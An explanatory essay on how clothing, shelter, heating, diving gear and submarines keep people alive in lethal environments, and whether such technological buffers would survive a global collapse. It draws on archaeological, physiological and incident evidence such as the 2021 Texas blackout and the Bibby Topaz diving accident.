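# How technology protects humans from hostile environments, and whether it would protect civilisation in a global catastrophe

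## Habitability depends on both environment and technology

Humans live in many places where the unaided body would soon fail. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that, without protection, even people used to the cold quickly succumb to hypothermia below about −1 °C, yet the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic lived through winter months that averaged −25 to −35 °C. Divers work where there is no air to breathe. People in Persian Gulf cities drink desalinated seawater and cool their buildings with electricity in summer. In each case people rely on a *technological buffer*, a tool or system that keeps conditions around the body survivable when the outside environment is not.

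*Habitability* means whether people can live in a place, given its environment and the technology and organisation they have. It matters to researchers who study global catastrophes, such as nuclear war or extreme climate change, because people with the right equipment might still be able to live on a planet where they couldn't survive unprotected. Some writers see humanity's record of adaptation as a reason to expect it to survive very large disasters. Others reply that the equipment depends on industry and trade, which the disaster may also destroy.

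### The argument from human range

The optimistic case starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* already occupies a larger range than any other land vertebrate. Boyd and colleagues argue that genes explain rather little of this. The people who left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago were tropical foragers, yet humans had reached the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. The northern steppe stayed at −20 °C for months at a time, and people survived there with tailored clothing, well-built shelters and techniques for making heat and light. Because humans could learn to make warm clothes, they could spread faster than a species that had to evolve a thicker coat for each new climate.

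The range of environments people lived in began to widen even earlier, inside Africa. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) matched 479 dated layers of human occupation to reconstructions of the climate at each place and time. In 91 of 100 repeats, a statistical model in which the climates that suited people could change over time did better than one in which they stayed the same. From about 70,000 years ago, well before the lasting spread into Eurasia, people made growing use of forests and deserts. The ability to move into harsh places is therefore far older than industry. No single invention seems to account for the expansion. The practices that archaeologists have documented from around that time are modest, such as burning vegetation, storing water and eating a wider range of foods.

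Niel Bowerman, a former climate physicist then at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave a 2019 talk called *Could climate change make Earth uninhabitable for humans?* He counts Earth as uninhabitable only if humans could not survive anywhere on it, even in cold regions that warming had made milder. He treats habitability as a function of both the environment and people's social, technological and economic tools. He guesses that Earth is unlikely to become uninhabitable if economic and technological development continue on their present course. Engineers are already working towards habitats on the Moon and Mars, and an Earth under drastic climate change would probably be much easier to live on.

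Taken by itself, that comparison is hard to dispute. A badly overheated Earth would still have oceans, soil and breathable air at the right pressure, none of which a Mars colony could count on.

Bowerman also points out that people do well today in very different climates. Average temperatures in Bahrain and St Petersburg differ by more than 16 °C, several times the 2 °C limit on global warming that international negotiators aim for. He calls this "really not a perfect analogy", because those two climates are static, unlike a warming one. The comparison also holds only if ecosystems adapt and "provided that everything else didn't fall apart around us".

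The comparison is also limited to the range of temperatures between the two cities. Warming would move St Petersburg towards temperatures like Bahrain's, but it would move Bahrain towards temperatures that few or no cities experience today. This greatly weakens a claim that Bahrain would remain habitable, but only slightly weakens a claim that the species would survive, since survival requires only some habitable places.

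Bowerman offers two cases from the deeper past, with the same caution. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a hot spell about 55 million years ago, Earth was around 12 degrees warmer than now and no mass extinction followed, though the warming was much slower than today's. About 11,000 years ago, parts of the planet warmed by some seven degrees in under a decade, and humans survived, though they were moving from a cold climate into a mild one. The later case is better evidence because it involved people and the change was fast. But those people were foragers who found or made nearly everything they used and did not depend on distant factories.

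A wide geographic range also helps protect a species against local disasters, such as a drought or an eruption in one region, but perhaps much less against global ones. Henry Shevlin's short post *Is human extinction a real risk of climate change?* reports that in the end-Triassic extinction, about 200 million years ago, land vertebrates with wide ranges did no better than those with narrow ones. This is weak evidence about humans, because Triassic animals had no stored supplies or clothing. Shevlin still finds it hard to picture climate change alone killing everyone.

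### What the argument holds fixed

Bahrain and St Petersburg have very different weather, but both can import machines, medicines and food from the same world economy. Comparing them therefore varies the environment (E) but not technology (T), whereas a catastrophe may damage both at once.

Bowerman raises this objection himself, asking whether Earth could become uninhabitable if a collapse returned humanity to the Stone Age and the climate also warmed extremely. He calls this the more interesting question but gives no firm answer, and he describes nearly everything in the talk as speculation. He guesses that climate change threatens humanity's future less by making the planet unlivable than by contributing to societal collapse or other dangers, but says he has no idea how likely such a collapse is.

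Foragers have survived harsh climates with simple tools they had learned to make as children, and industrial societies have done well across the whole range of present climates. This evidence does not cover people who lose their industrial tools, never learned to make the older ones, and face a climate worse than any humans have known.

In *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, Simon Beard, a philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains why losing technology would do so much harm. In past mass extinctions, efficient specialists tended to die out and generalists tended to survive. Humanity looks like the ultimate generalist, having survived on the Moon, on the Antarctic ice and at the bottom of the Mariana Trench. But it has done this by making almost every individual a specialist who depends on global systems.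 The species can adapt to nearly anything while those systems run, but if they stopped, most people would have only their own specialised skills to rely on.

Beard's colleague Haydn Belfield adds an image from Luke Kemp, a third Cambridge researcher, of a ladder without rungs. When earlier societies collapsed, most people dropped one rung, back to farms that their families had never left. Modern societies have climbed much higher and knocked out the rungs below them. The image fits London better than rural Ethiopia. Luisa Rodriguez estimates in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* that there are probably between one and two billion subsistence farmers in the world, and many of them are still on a low rung. Beard also complains more broadly that economies reward efficiency and growth and treat redundancy as waste, so new technology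 tends to bring new fragility. A more general version of this worry is called the fragile world hypothesis.

Individual places show the same dependence. *Habitability for a connected, unequal and changing world* (Sterly, Borderon and colleagues, 2025) defines habitability as a quality of the relation between people and a place, and stresses that links to distant places can make an otherwise uninhabitable locality fit for settlement. A desert city is habitable partly because mines, refineries and factories on other continents serve it through many *supply chains*, the sequences of producers and carriers that provide a good, including its materials, energy and spare parts. The places where people live today are therefore also places that goods can reach.

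Sterly and colleagues consider a place habitable only if people can lead healthy, meaningful and dignified lives there. Bowerman sets a lower standard, counting Earth as habitable as long as someone can survive somewhere on it. A catastrophe could therefore make most of Earth uninhabitable by their standard but leave it habitable by his.

### Individuals, the species and civilisation

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things that a buffer might protect: an individual, a population and an industrial society. A diver's gas supply protects only the diver, who will die within minutes if it fails. When many families know how to sew caribou-skin clothing, that knowledge protects a population and outlasts any one parka or tailor. A power grid protects individuals too, but it also powers the pumps, railways and hospitals that an industrial society needs to survive.

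Extinction means that no humans are left, but collapse is harder to define. Rodriguez defines *civilisational collapse* as an event in which nearly all *critical systems* worldwide produce little or nothing for more than six months. These systems are industrial food production, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Bowerman defines collapse economically, as a fall in global GDP of more than 80% in under a decade. If GDP fell that far but most countries kept some water and power running, Bowerman's definition would count it as a collapse and Rodriguez's would not. Rodriguez's definition has the advantage here of naming the systems on which buffers depend.

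Neither definition requires the damage to be permanent. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* does include difficulty of recovery in the term, and compares a collapsed society to a collapsed house, which gives no shelter until people rebuild it from the ground up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the duration of a collapse and its recoverability as separate matters, which seems cleaner. A world without electricity for eight months has collapsed by Rodriguez's definition, whether or not it can rebuild its grids.

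Civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct. Rodriguez thinks it exceedingly unlikely that humanity would die out within a generation, even if a catastrophe killed half of all people and critical systems failed, so long as the climate and most physical infrastructure were spared. The range of places humans have lived supports the view that the species could survive. It is much weaker evidence that civilisation could, because civilisation needs large numbers of people living close together and trading. Hallett and colleagues warn that the early populations of the African deserts were probably neither large nor stable, and a future Earth could likewise be habitable in scattered places for a few million people. The survival of the species would also not protect individuals who depend on technology to live, such as people who need dialysis three times a week.

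### What every buffer needs, and how long it lasts

Every buffer, simple or complicated, requires four things: the device itself, energy or other consumables, spare parts and the materials to make them, and people who can use and repair it. The Inuit winter camp that Boyd and colleagues describe was elaborately engineered. A lamp could warm the inside of a snow house to 10–20 °C, while a lining of skins kept the snow walls near freezing. The bone needles used to sew waterproof boots had to make holes narrower than the thread. Boyd and colleagues argue that no individual could have invented all of this in one lifetime.

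| Need | Winter camp of the Central Inuit | Air-conditioned flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device | Snow house, layered clothing, soapstone lamp | Compressor, fans, sealed refrigerant circuit |
| Energy or consumables | Seal fat | Electricity from the grid |
| Spare parts and materials | Snow, caribou skin, sinew, bone, moss | Motors, circuit boards, refrigerant |
| Skilled people | Hunters, builders and sewers in the camp | Repair technicians, grid operators, factory workers |

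The camp could meet most of its needs from the land and ice around it, whereas the flat can meet almost none of its needs from inside the city. Industrial needs also depend on one another. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), which considers how people might eat if crops failed everywhere, notes that survivors of a collapse would find many kinds of power plant hard to maintain, and that losing power would in turn make manufacturing and repair harder. Some materials come from very few places. Growing microbes for food requires cobalt, for instance, and according to the report cobalt minerals generally come from overseas, so a small group might have a working fermenter but lack the cobalt to use it.

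*Endurance* is how long a buffer keeps working after outside supplies stop. For any one consumable it is the stock divided by the rate of use minus the rate of local resupply:

endurance = stock ÷ (use − local resupply)

For example, a clinic might have 600 litres of diesel, a generator that burns 20 litres a day, and a nearby farm that can make 5 litres of biodiesel a day. Its endurance is 600 ÷ (20 − 5), or 40 days. If the staff halve their use to 10 litres a day, the fuel lasts three times as long, or 120 days. But endurance is limited by whichever necessity runs out first. If the generator's filters clog after 25 days and nobody has spares, the clinic loses power then, even though it still has fuel.

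Where local resupply equals or exceeds use, the formula sets no limit, and the buffer can run for as long as its surroundings and its skilled people last. Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845, the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, which carried food for three years and became trapped in the ice at King William Island. The crew never learned to feed themselves there, so local resupply stayed close to zero, and when the stores ran short all of them died. The island lies in the heartland of the Netsilik Inuit, who had lived there for almost a thousand years, and its main harbour's name means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and brought his crew out alive.

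Amundsen's crew could learn because the Netsilik were there to teach them and there were still seals under the ice. A worldwide catastrophe could change both conditions. It could also affect the other terms of the formula, since fires may destroy the stock and a colder climate raises the rate at which a stove burns fuel.

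## Clothing and shelter against cold

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, or roughly 58 watts for each square metre of skin. Body temperature stays steady only while heat leaves at the same rate as the body makes it:

heat stored = heat produced − heat lost through skin and clothing − heat lost by breath and evaporation

When the body loses more heat than it produces, it cools. Blood vessels in the skin then narrow, which keeps warm blood in the trunk but exposes fingers, toes and ears to frostbite. The muscles also shiver, which can raise heat production several-fold until the person runs out of energy.

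If that isn't enough, the core temperature drops from its normal 37 °C. Hypothermia begins below 35 °C, and Science News Explores' *Extreme survival* describes its usual course. The person shivers, then breathes slowly and shallowly, and becomes sleepy, confused and clumsy. Later the pulse weakens and the person may pass out. The confusion is itself dangerous, because the person may no longer be able to fasten a coat or light a stove. People occasionally survive much lower body temperatures. In 1999 the skier Anna Bågenholm recovered after her body had cooled to 14 °C in freezing water under thick ice, but she needed a helicopter, prolonged CPR and a hospital machine that warmed and oxygenated her blood outside her body.

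### How much insulation a person needs

Clothing keeps people warm mainly by holding a layer of air still, since still air conducts heat poorly. Engineers measure the effect in *clo*. One clo is 0.155 square metres kelvin per watt, about the insulation of a business suit, and it keeps a resting person comfortable in a still room at 21 °C. The insulation a person needs depends on the temperature gap and on how much heat must pass through the clothes:

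clo needed = (skin temperature − air temperature) ÷ (0.155 × dry heat loss)

Someone resting outdoors at −20 °C produces heat at the standard resting rate of 58.2 watts per square metre of body surface. If a quarter of that leaves by breath and evaporation, the remaining 43.7 watts, called dry heat loss, must pass through the clothing. With skin at 33 °C, the gap between skin and air is 53 degrees. One clo of insulation is 0.155 m²·°C/W, so the person needs 53 ÷ (0.155 × 43.7), or about 7.8 clo. Someone walking at a steady pace produces three times as much heat and needs only about 2.6 clo.

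These totals include the insulation from the thin film of air that clings to the outside of the clothes. The same calculation for a resting person at 21 °C gives 1.8 clo, of which the suit supplies 1, so the air film must supply about 0.8. The person resting at −20 °C therefore needs about 7 clo of clothing, but thermal underwear under insulated overalls provides about 1.4.

| Air temperature | Asleep | Resting awake | Walking at about 5 km/h |
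| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −35 °C | 12.6 clo | 10.1 clo | 3.4 clo |
| −20 °C | 9.8 clo | 7.8 clo | 2.6 clo |
| 10 °C | 4.2 clo | 3.4 clo | 1.1 clo |
| 21 °C | 2.2 clo | 1.8 clo | 0.6 clo |

These calculations are rough because they assume the body is evenly covered, which is never true of the hands and face. They still show why people in very cold places need shelter as well as clothes. At −35 °C, a good coat is enough for someone walking, but someone sleeping needs nearly four times as much insulation, or 12.6 clo. In a snow house warmed to 10 °C by a lamp, the sleeper needs only 4.2 clo, which a pile of furs can supply.

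Someone dressed for walking in the cold can cool quickly if they have to stop. Suppose a hiker at −20 °C, wearing just enough clothing for walking, breaks an ankle and sits down. The hiker then loses heat three times as fast as a resting body can replace it. For a 70 kg adult, the shortfall would cool the body by an average of 1 °C about every 26 minutes. This estimate leaves out shivering and the narrowing of blood vessels, which slow the cooling.

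Wet clothing insulates poorly because water conducts heat roughly 25 times as well as still air. If water filled all the air spaces in 7 clo of clothing, about 0.3 clo would remain. If damp halved the insulation of the person resting in 7.8 clo, that person would stay in heat balance only down to about 6.5 °C, instead of −20 °C. Drying the clothes on the body also uses body heat, and evaporating half a litre of water takes as much as a resting adult produces in three hours.

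The water in wet clothing is often the wearer's own sweat. Someone who puts on 7.8 clo of insulation to sit still and then starts walking produces 175 watts of heat per square metre of body surface, but the clothes let only 44 through. Most of the remaining heat has to leave through sweating, and the sweat soaks the clothes or freezes in them. People who work in the cold therefore have to shed layers before they feel hot.

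Wind cools a clothed person by stripping away the layer of still air outside the clothes and by pushing cold air in through gaps. A loose cloak that is warm enough on a calm day may be nearly useless in a gale, so a garment's fit matters as well as its thickness.

### When people began to wear clothes

Leather and plant fibre rarely survive for more than a few thousand years (*The Origins of Fashion*, 2026), so researchers have to date early clothing indirectly, from parasites and tools.

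In *Origin of Clothing Lice Indicates Early Clothing Use by Anatomically Modern Humans* (2011), Toups, Kitchen and colleagues used the genes of lice to estimate when people began wearing clothes. Head lice live in hair, but clothing lice live in garments and could hardly have become a separate population before people wore garments regularly. They compared four genes in the two types and calibrated the rate of genetic change using the split between human and chimpanzee lice. The most probable date for the divergence was 83,000 years ago, and the median estimate was 170,000. They concluded that modern humans in Africa wore clothes by at least 83,000 years ago.

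"At least" is too strong, because the lice alone cannot rule out a date well after people left Africa. The 95% interval runs from 29,000 to 691,000 years ago. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation* (2025) suggests that clothing lice may have evolved on Neanderthals or their relatives the Denisovans and moved to modern humans later. In that case, the lice would still be evidence of early clothing, but of clothing worn by Neanderthals or Denisovans.

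Tools give firmer dates. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* (Gilligan, d'Errico and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simple clothing, which hangs loosely and gives little protection from wind, from complex clothing, which fits the body and can be layered. Fitted clothing requires a tool that can pierce hide. Bone awls, pointed tools without an eye, appear at Blombos Cave in southern Africa about 73,000 to 70,000 years ago, and wear on the bone tools there suggests that people used most of them to pierce soft material such as worked hide. These dates fit well with evidence that humans spread more widely within Africa from about 70,000 years ago.

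Eyed needles came much later. The oldest known, from Denisova Cave in southern Siberia, are about 40,000 years old. Gilligan and colleagues argue that awls were enough for tailoring, which archaeologists used to date from the first needles. At Canyars in Spain, someone punched rows of holes through leather laid on a piece of bone 39,600 years ago, some 14,000 years before needles reached the region. A needle pierces the hide and carries the thread in one movement, so it made fine sewing faster. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that people wanted fine sewing for underclothes and decoration, though they admit there is little direct evidence of Ice Age underwear.

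Adding one layer can almost double the insulation of an outfit. In modern woven clothes, people need four layers to survive winters with average monthly temperatures of −10 to −20 °C. Fur insulates better and lets through less wind, and Gilligan and colleagues estimate that two layers of it would probably be enough.

The clearest case is Yana, a group of sites in Arctic Siberia at 71° north, where people lived 33,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found 192 eyed needles, 79 awls (both counts include fragments) and four needle cases there. The needles come in eight varieties, which suggests that people used different ones to sew items such as underclothes, mittens, boots and tent covers. The sites also contained bones of reindeer, bison, hare and mammoth, according to *Beringia and the peopling of the Western Hemisphere*. These animals could have provided meat, hides and bone for new needles.

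A needle alone is weaker evidence of warm clothing than it seems. *Ethnographic meta-analysis shows that thermoregulation activities predict needle and awl use* (Litynski, Field and Haas, 2026) covers 467 documents on 59 Indigenous groups in North America. Clothing was the most common use for needles and awls, but it made up only 14% of classifiable uses, and 69% had nothing to do with keeping warm. People also used them to tattoo, stitch wounds and make baskets. The likelihood of a mention of the tools rose from 37% where the coldest month averages a minimum of 12.9 °C to 52% where it averages −35.5 °C, but the trend was statistically weak. The link with cold was stronger for clothing alone. Litynski and colleagues also point to groups in cold Patagonia who made no tailored leather clothing. Yana's latitude and very large sewing kit are stronger evidence of warm clothing than the mere presence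 of needles there.

### Living in polar cold with and without shipments

Inuit winter camps and modern Antarctic stations both keep people comfortable in lethal cold. Inuit traditionally wore two suits of caribou skin in winter, the inner one with the hair against the body and the outer one with the hair facing out. The hair trapped air, and a hunter could loosen the hood or hem while running to let heat escape and keep sweat from building up. Families could replace worn-out suits with skins from the next season's hunt.

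A poor autumn hunt could leave an Arctic family short of good skins for winter clothing, and some Arctic groups lost the ability to make certain tools when the people who knew how died. But a war or a bank failure on another continent would not have stopped a family from making a parka.

Antarctic stations, by contrast, depend on supplies from outside. McMurdo, the largest, receives most of its fuel and heavy cargo from ships that follow an icebreaker in once a year, near the end of the southern summer. Aircraft and tractor trains then carry some of that fuel inland to the American station at the South Pole, which burns it for heat and electricity. Flights to the Pole stop in mid-February and start again in late October or early November, so when the last aircraft leaves, the station must hold more than eight months of fuel, food and medicine, plus a safety margin.

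In the endurance formula, local resupply of food and fuel at the Pole is close to zero, because nothing grows on the ice sheet and no animals live there. If the tanks held twelve months of fuel on the day of the last flight and the spring flights never came, the crew would have about three or four months of fuel left when relief was due. By shutting buildings and crowding into a few rooms from the start, they might make the twelve months of fuel last twenty-four, if the generators kept running and the food lasted. A worldwide collapse would also remove the ships and aircraft that could take them home.

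People stranded on the Antarctic coast would have a better chance. In 1912 six men of Robert Falcon Scott's last expedition, stranded without proper winter supplies, spent the winter in a snow cave, eating seals and penguins and burning blubber for heat and light. All six survived, though in miserable condition. But they were a small group close to a food source, and a modern station may have far more people to feed and nobody with experience of butchering seals. The stations are therefore poor evidence that people could live anywhere without industrial support.

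### What lasts when trade stops

Most people in cold countries depend on outside supplies more than people at the camp and less than people at the station. Their clothes would last for years if trade stopped. A coat needs nothing in storage and very little in use, and anyone with a needle and thread can patch it. This is as true of synthetic insulation as of wool or down.

Replacing clothing is harder, because polyester, nylon and waterproof membranes come from petrochemical plants and a village cannot make them. It can make wool and leather if it has the animals and somebody who knows how to spin, tan and sew. The loss of trade would cause clothing shortages slowly, so people would have some time to learn these skills.

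Home heating would fail much sooner. Walls, roofs and loft insulation need no supplies and may last for decades, but most heating needs a steady supply of fuel or electricity. A gas boiler needs gas under pressure and usually electricity for its pump and controls, so a power cut can stop it even when gas is still available. A heat pump, which is in effect an air conditioner run in reverse, stops as soon as the power fails. A wood stove needs only a chimney, an axe and trees nearby, so a farmhouse in a forest would be fairly secure. Stoves would be little help in a tower block with no flues, and a large city would soon cut down the woods within reach.

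A house cools gradually once its heating stops. If it starts at 20 °C, the air outside stays at −5 °C, and the difference between them halves each day, the rooms fall to 7.5 °C after one day, about 1 °C after two, and below freezing by the third. By the second night a sleeper needs almost 6 clo of insulation. A fit adult with plenty of bedding can manage this, but it is much harder for a frail person living alone.

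### The Texas power failure of February 2021

In February 2021 millions of people in Texas lost power in freezing weather. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body responsible for grid reliability, found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand the state's grid had ever met. Operators cut power to whole areas to stop the grid from collapsing completely. Some people had no power for four days, and temperatures stayed below freezing for more than six.

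The cold had disabled the equipment that was supposed to protect people from it. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reported the inquiry's finding that the main cause of the blackouts was frozen equipment at power plants, followed by freezing at the gas wells and processing plants that supplied them. The blackouts then cut power to some of those gas facilities, further reducing the fuel supply. Some places also lost water as pipes burst and reservoirs ran low.

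Even the number of people affected is uncertain. FERC and NERC give more than 4.5 million, while *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* gives roughly 12 million. The two figures would agree if the lower one counted homes rather than people, with two to three people in each.

The state's final count was 246 deaths (Svitek, The Texas Tribune, 2022). Insurance Journal (2022) gives the breakdown. Exposure to cold killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or older. Older people tend to shiver less and notice cold later, so they would be the first to suffer in a cooling house. Another 25 people died when existing illnesses got worse, for instance because they lost dialysis or oxygen treatment. Carbon monoxide killed 19. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm* lists generators, grills and cars left running in enclosed spaces among the sources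 of the gas. Ten others died from injuries in fires. Some of those killed by carbon monoxide or fire had been trying to replace the heating they had lost.

The official figure of 246 is probably much too low. It includes only deaths that officials could individually tie to the storm, and a heart attack in a freezing flat may be recorded simply as a heart attack. KUT's *Texas Winter Storm Death Toll Could Be Much Higher* (2021) reported that BuzzFeed News had estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978, by subtracting the number of deaths normally expected from the total. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who advises the World Health Organization on deaths from COVID-19, later put the toll at 814 after excluding deaths from the pandemic, but called that number "very, very preliminary", according to KUT (2022). A toll of 700 or 800 seems a better guess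 than 246, though the exact number is unknown.

To judge the value of heated housing, we need to know whether these people died of the weather or of the power failure. Karlinsky mainly blames the power failure. He found no similar rise in deaths in neighbouring states that had bad weather but kept their electricity, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). That comparison is good but imperfect, since houses further north may be better built for cold. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing 1,174 nursing homes within Texas, of which 231 reported losing power or water. Mortality was 0.13 percentage points higher in those homes than in the others (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23). The effect is small in absolute terms, but these homes had staff to find blankets and move residents,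 unlike old people living alone.

In the 2021 Texas blackout, between 2 and 18 people died for every 100,000 who lost power, depending on which figures one combines. Few Texans own serious winter clothing, but they had blankets, food in the kitchen and often a friend with electricity, and the power came back within days. The Texas grid stayed up through another winter storm in January 2026, but experts told The Texas Tribune (2026) that this storm was much less severe. The 2021 death rate is a poor guide to a blackout that lasted all winter, because food and clean water would run short while houses stayed cold.

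## Diving equipment and sealed habitats

Divers, submarine crews and astronauts have to bring much more of their environment with them than polar travellers, who need warm clothing but can still breathe the air around them. There is no air to breathe underwater or in space, and someone cut off from oxygen usually passes out within a minute or two.

### What a diver has to carry

According to Ingenia's *How engineering is unlocking the secrets of the deep*, the pressure on a diver rises by one bar for every 10 metres of depth, and one bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere at sea level. Just 2 metres down, the extra pressure is about two tonnes on each square metre of the body. Chest muscles can't draw surface air down a tube against that pressure, so the diver needs gas at the same pressure as the water. A regulator supplies it from a high-pressure cylinder with each breath.

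Gas at higher pressure is denser, so each breath takes more from the cylinder:

minutes of gas = (cylinder volume × cylinder pressure) ÷ (breathing rate × surrounding pressure)

A 12-litre cylinder at 200 bar holds about 2,400 litres of air, measured at surface pressure. For a diver breathing 20 litres a minute, it lasts 120 minutes at the surface. At 30 metres the surrounding pressure is 4 bar, so the same cylinder lasts 30 minutes. These times assume that the diver empties the cylinder and stays calm. Someone who is frightened or swimming hard may breathe twice as fast.

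The diver also has to surface safely. Under pressure, nitrogen from the air dissolves into the blood and tissues, and if the diver rises too fast it forms bubbles. This causes decompression sickness, or "the bends", whose effects range from joint pain to much more serious harm. According to Ingenia, a diver might spend about an hour at 15 metres, or about eight minutes at 40 metres, and still surface without a stop. The cylinder above would last 48 minutes at 15 metres, so the air runs out first. At 40 metres it would last 24 minutes, three times as long as the diver can stay without having to stop on the way up, and a bigger cylinder would not extend that limit.

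Cold also limits how long a diver can stay underwater. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Background and Significance*, which explains its research on diving suits, estimates that an unprotected diver becomes hypothermic after 15 minutes in water at 5 °C, and that a 5 mm wetsuit extends this to an hour and a half. The first figure looks pessimistic, since cold-water instructors usually allow an adult about half an hour even in icy water. Wetsuits also insulate less at depth, because water pressure compresses the tiny gas bubbles in the rubber that provide the insulation. In laboratory tests, a good 8 mm suit material lost about half its insulation at 30 metres.

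A diver can make gas last longer by recycling it. At 30 metres, the diver in the example breathes in about 17 litres of oxygen a minute, uses perhaps one, and breathes the rest out into the sea. A *rebreather* absorbs the carbon dioxide from exhaled gas and adds back only the oxygen the body has used. A 2-litre cylinder of oxygen at 200 bar could then last more than six hours at any depth, although the chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide usually runs out sooner. However, a rebreather is a more complicated device, and if a sensor or valve fails, the diver can pass out without warning.

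### Living under pressure

Once the tissues have absorbed all the gas they can hold at a given depth, staying longer adds nothing to the time needed for decompression. Companies that build and repair offshore oil, gas and wind installations take advantage of this through *saturation diving*, which usually works as follows:

1. The divers enter a steel chamber on a ship, and technicians raise the pressure inside to match the worksite.
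2. They live in the chamber between shifts, sometimes for weeks.
3. For each shift they climb into a diving bell at the same pressure, which the ship lowers to the seabed.
4. Two divers swim out through the bottom of the bell while a third stays inside to help them if something goes wrong.
5. When the whole job is over, technicians slowly reduce the pressure in the chamber. From 200 metres this takes about eight days, whether the job lasted two days or two weeks.

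The divers can't breathe ordinary air at these depths. At 90 metres its oxygen would be concentrated enough to cause convulsions, and its nitrogen would intoxicate them. They breathe mostly helium with a little oxygen instead. Helium carries heat away quickly, so they need hot water pumped through their suits. Gas, hot water, electricity and communications reach the diver through an *umbilical*, a bundle of hoses and cables that runs to the bell and from there to the ship.

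A saturation diver at 200 metres needs eight days to return to surface pressure, while an astronaut on the space station can be back on Earth within hours.

### The Bibby Topaz accident

On 18 September 2012, the umbilical of diver Chris Lemons snapped in the North Sea. Lemons and a colleague were working 90 metres down in a drilling template, a steel structure on the seabed, below the support ship Bibby Topaz. The ship held its position without an anchor, using *dynamic positioning*, in which computers control the thrusters. The times below come from an account in the forum thread *Bibby Offshore DSV Loses DP in 30 knots with divers below*.

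| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22:10 | Alarms sound on the bridge; the supervisor orders both divers back to the bell |
| About 22:12 | The drifting ship pulls Lemons's snagged umbilical until it snaps; all contact ends |
| 22:17 | The crew regains control by hand, about 240 metres off position |
| 22:40 | The ship is back near the template |
| 22:46 | The other diver has brought Lemons to the platform under the bell |
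| 22:48 | Lemons is inside the bell, unconscious but breathing |

Lemons had lost gas, heat and communications together because they all ran through one bundle. He was left with the emergency gas on his back, which he estimated would last six to eight minutes, he told GB News in *Diver Chris Lemons explains how he was left for dead*. At 90 metres the surrounding pressure is 10 bar, so even a full 12-litre cylinder would last a calm diver only 12 minutes and one breathing twice as fast only six, which is consistent with his estimate.

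But the rescue took about 36 minutes. The National's *'Last Breath'* reports that he went without air for around half an hour and that nobody knows for certain how he survived. Cold probably reduced his brain's need for oxygen. Since he was breathing when he reached the bell, his cylinders may also have lasted longer than he thought. He recovered fully. The team finished decompression on 22 September, four days after the accident.

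In *Serious DP diving incident* (2013), IMCA, a trade body for marine contractors, reports that a diving support vessel drifted in a 30-knot wind after a data link jammed between its positioning computers and the equipment they controlled. The link's modules went into their fail-safe state, which set the thrusters to zero. The ship had plenty of gas and hot water for its divers throughout. Investigators found loose fuse connections and poor earthing but no definite cause of the jam. Britain's safety regulator thought a single fault was the probable cause, according to Riviera's *HSE issues warning after DSV suffers DP incident*, although the ship's positioning system belonged to a class that is supposed to withstand any single fault in its active components.

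Lemons was very lucky. IMCA's *Trapped diver umbilical incident resulting in diver fatality* (2009) describes a diver working at 56 metres who died after a barge moved and his umbilical apparently snagged, cutting off his gas.

Seabed habitats also depend on supplies from the surface, and their designers plan for losing them. In October 2025 the ocean technology company DEEP unveiled a pilot habitat for four people, who would spend a week at a depth of about 15 metres. A floating buoy supplies its air, power and communications. If the buoy fails, the crew can use gas stored in cylinders around the habitat. There is enough for them to decompress, which takes about a day, and swim to the surface, but not enough to live on for long.

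In 1962 two of Jacques Cousteau's divers lived for six days in an underwater habitat at 11 metres, and Cousteau predicted that people would be born on the sea floor by 2000, as Rozwadowski recounts in *Bringing Humanity Full Circle Back into the Sea*. DEEP's pilot habitat is only slightly deeper, and its missions are only a day longer. Saturation divers work far deeper for weeks at a time, so the lack of underwater towns may have more to do with people having little reason to live there than with inadequate equipment.

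### Nuclear submarines

A submarine's strong hull keeps the air inside close to surface pressure, so the crew avoids decompression. Before nuclear power, the battery was the main limit on how long a submarine could stay underwater. According to BGR's *Nuclear Submarines Can Stay Underwater For Months*, diesel-electric boats could travel slowly underwater for at most four days before they needed air for the engines that recharged the battery.

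A reactor removes that limit and powers the machines that keep the air breathable. USS Nautilus' *How Do Submariners Breathe Underwater* (2022) describes the American oxygen generator, which passes 350 to 1,050 amperes through cells of water and potassium hydroxide to split the water into hydrogen and oxygen. At 1,050 amperes, one cell makes about 3.9 litres of oxygen a minute, enough for nine people. A crew of 140 would need 16 cells and about 130 litres of pure water a day, which the submarine distils from the sea. Scrubbers remove carbon dioxide from the air, and burners remove carbon monoxide and hydrogen.

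A submarine takes oxygen from the ocean and discharges carbon dioxide into it, so it doesn't really recycle its air. It replaces oxygen and water from the sea as fast as the crew uses them, and neither runs out while the machinery works. The Royal Navy's *HMS Vanguard (S28)* states that food is the only limit on the boat's range.

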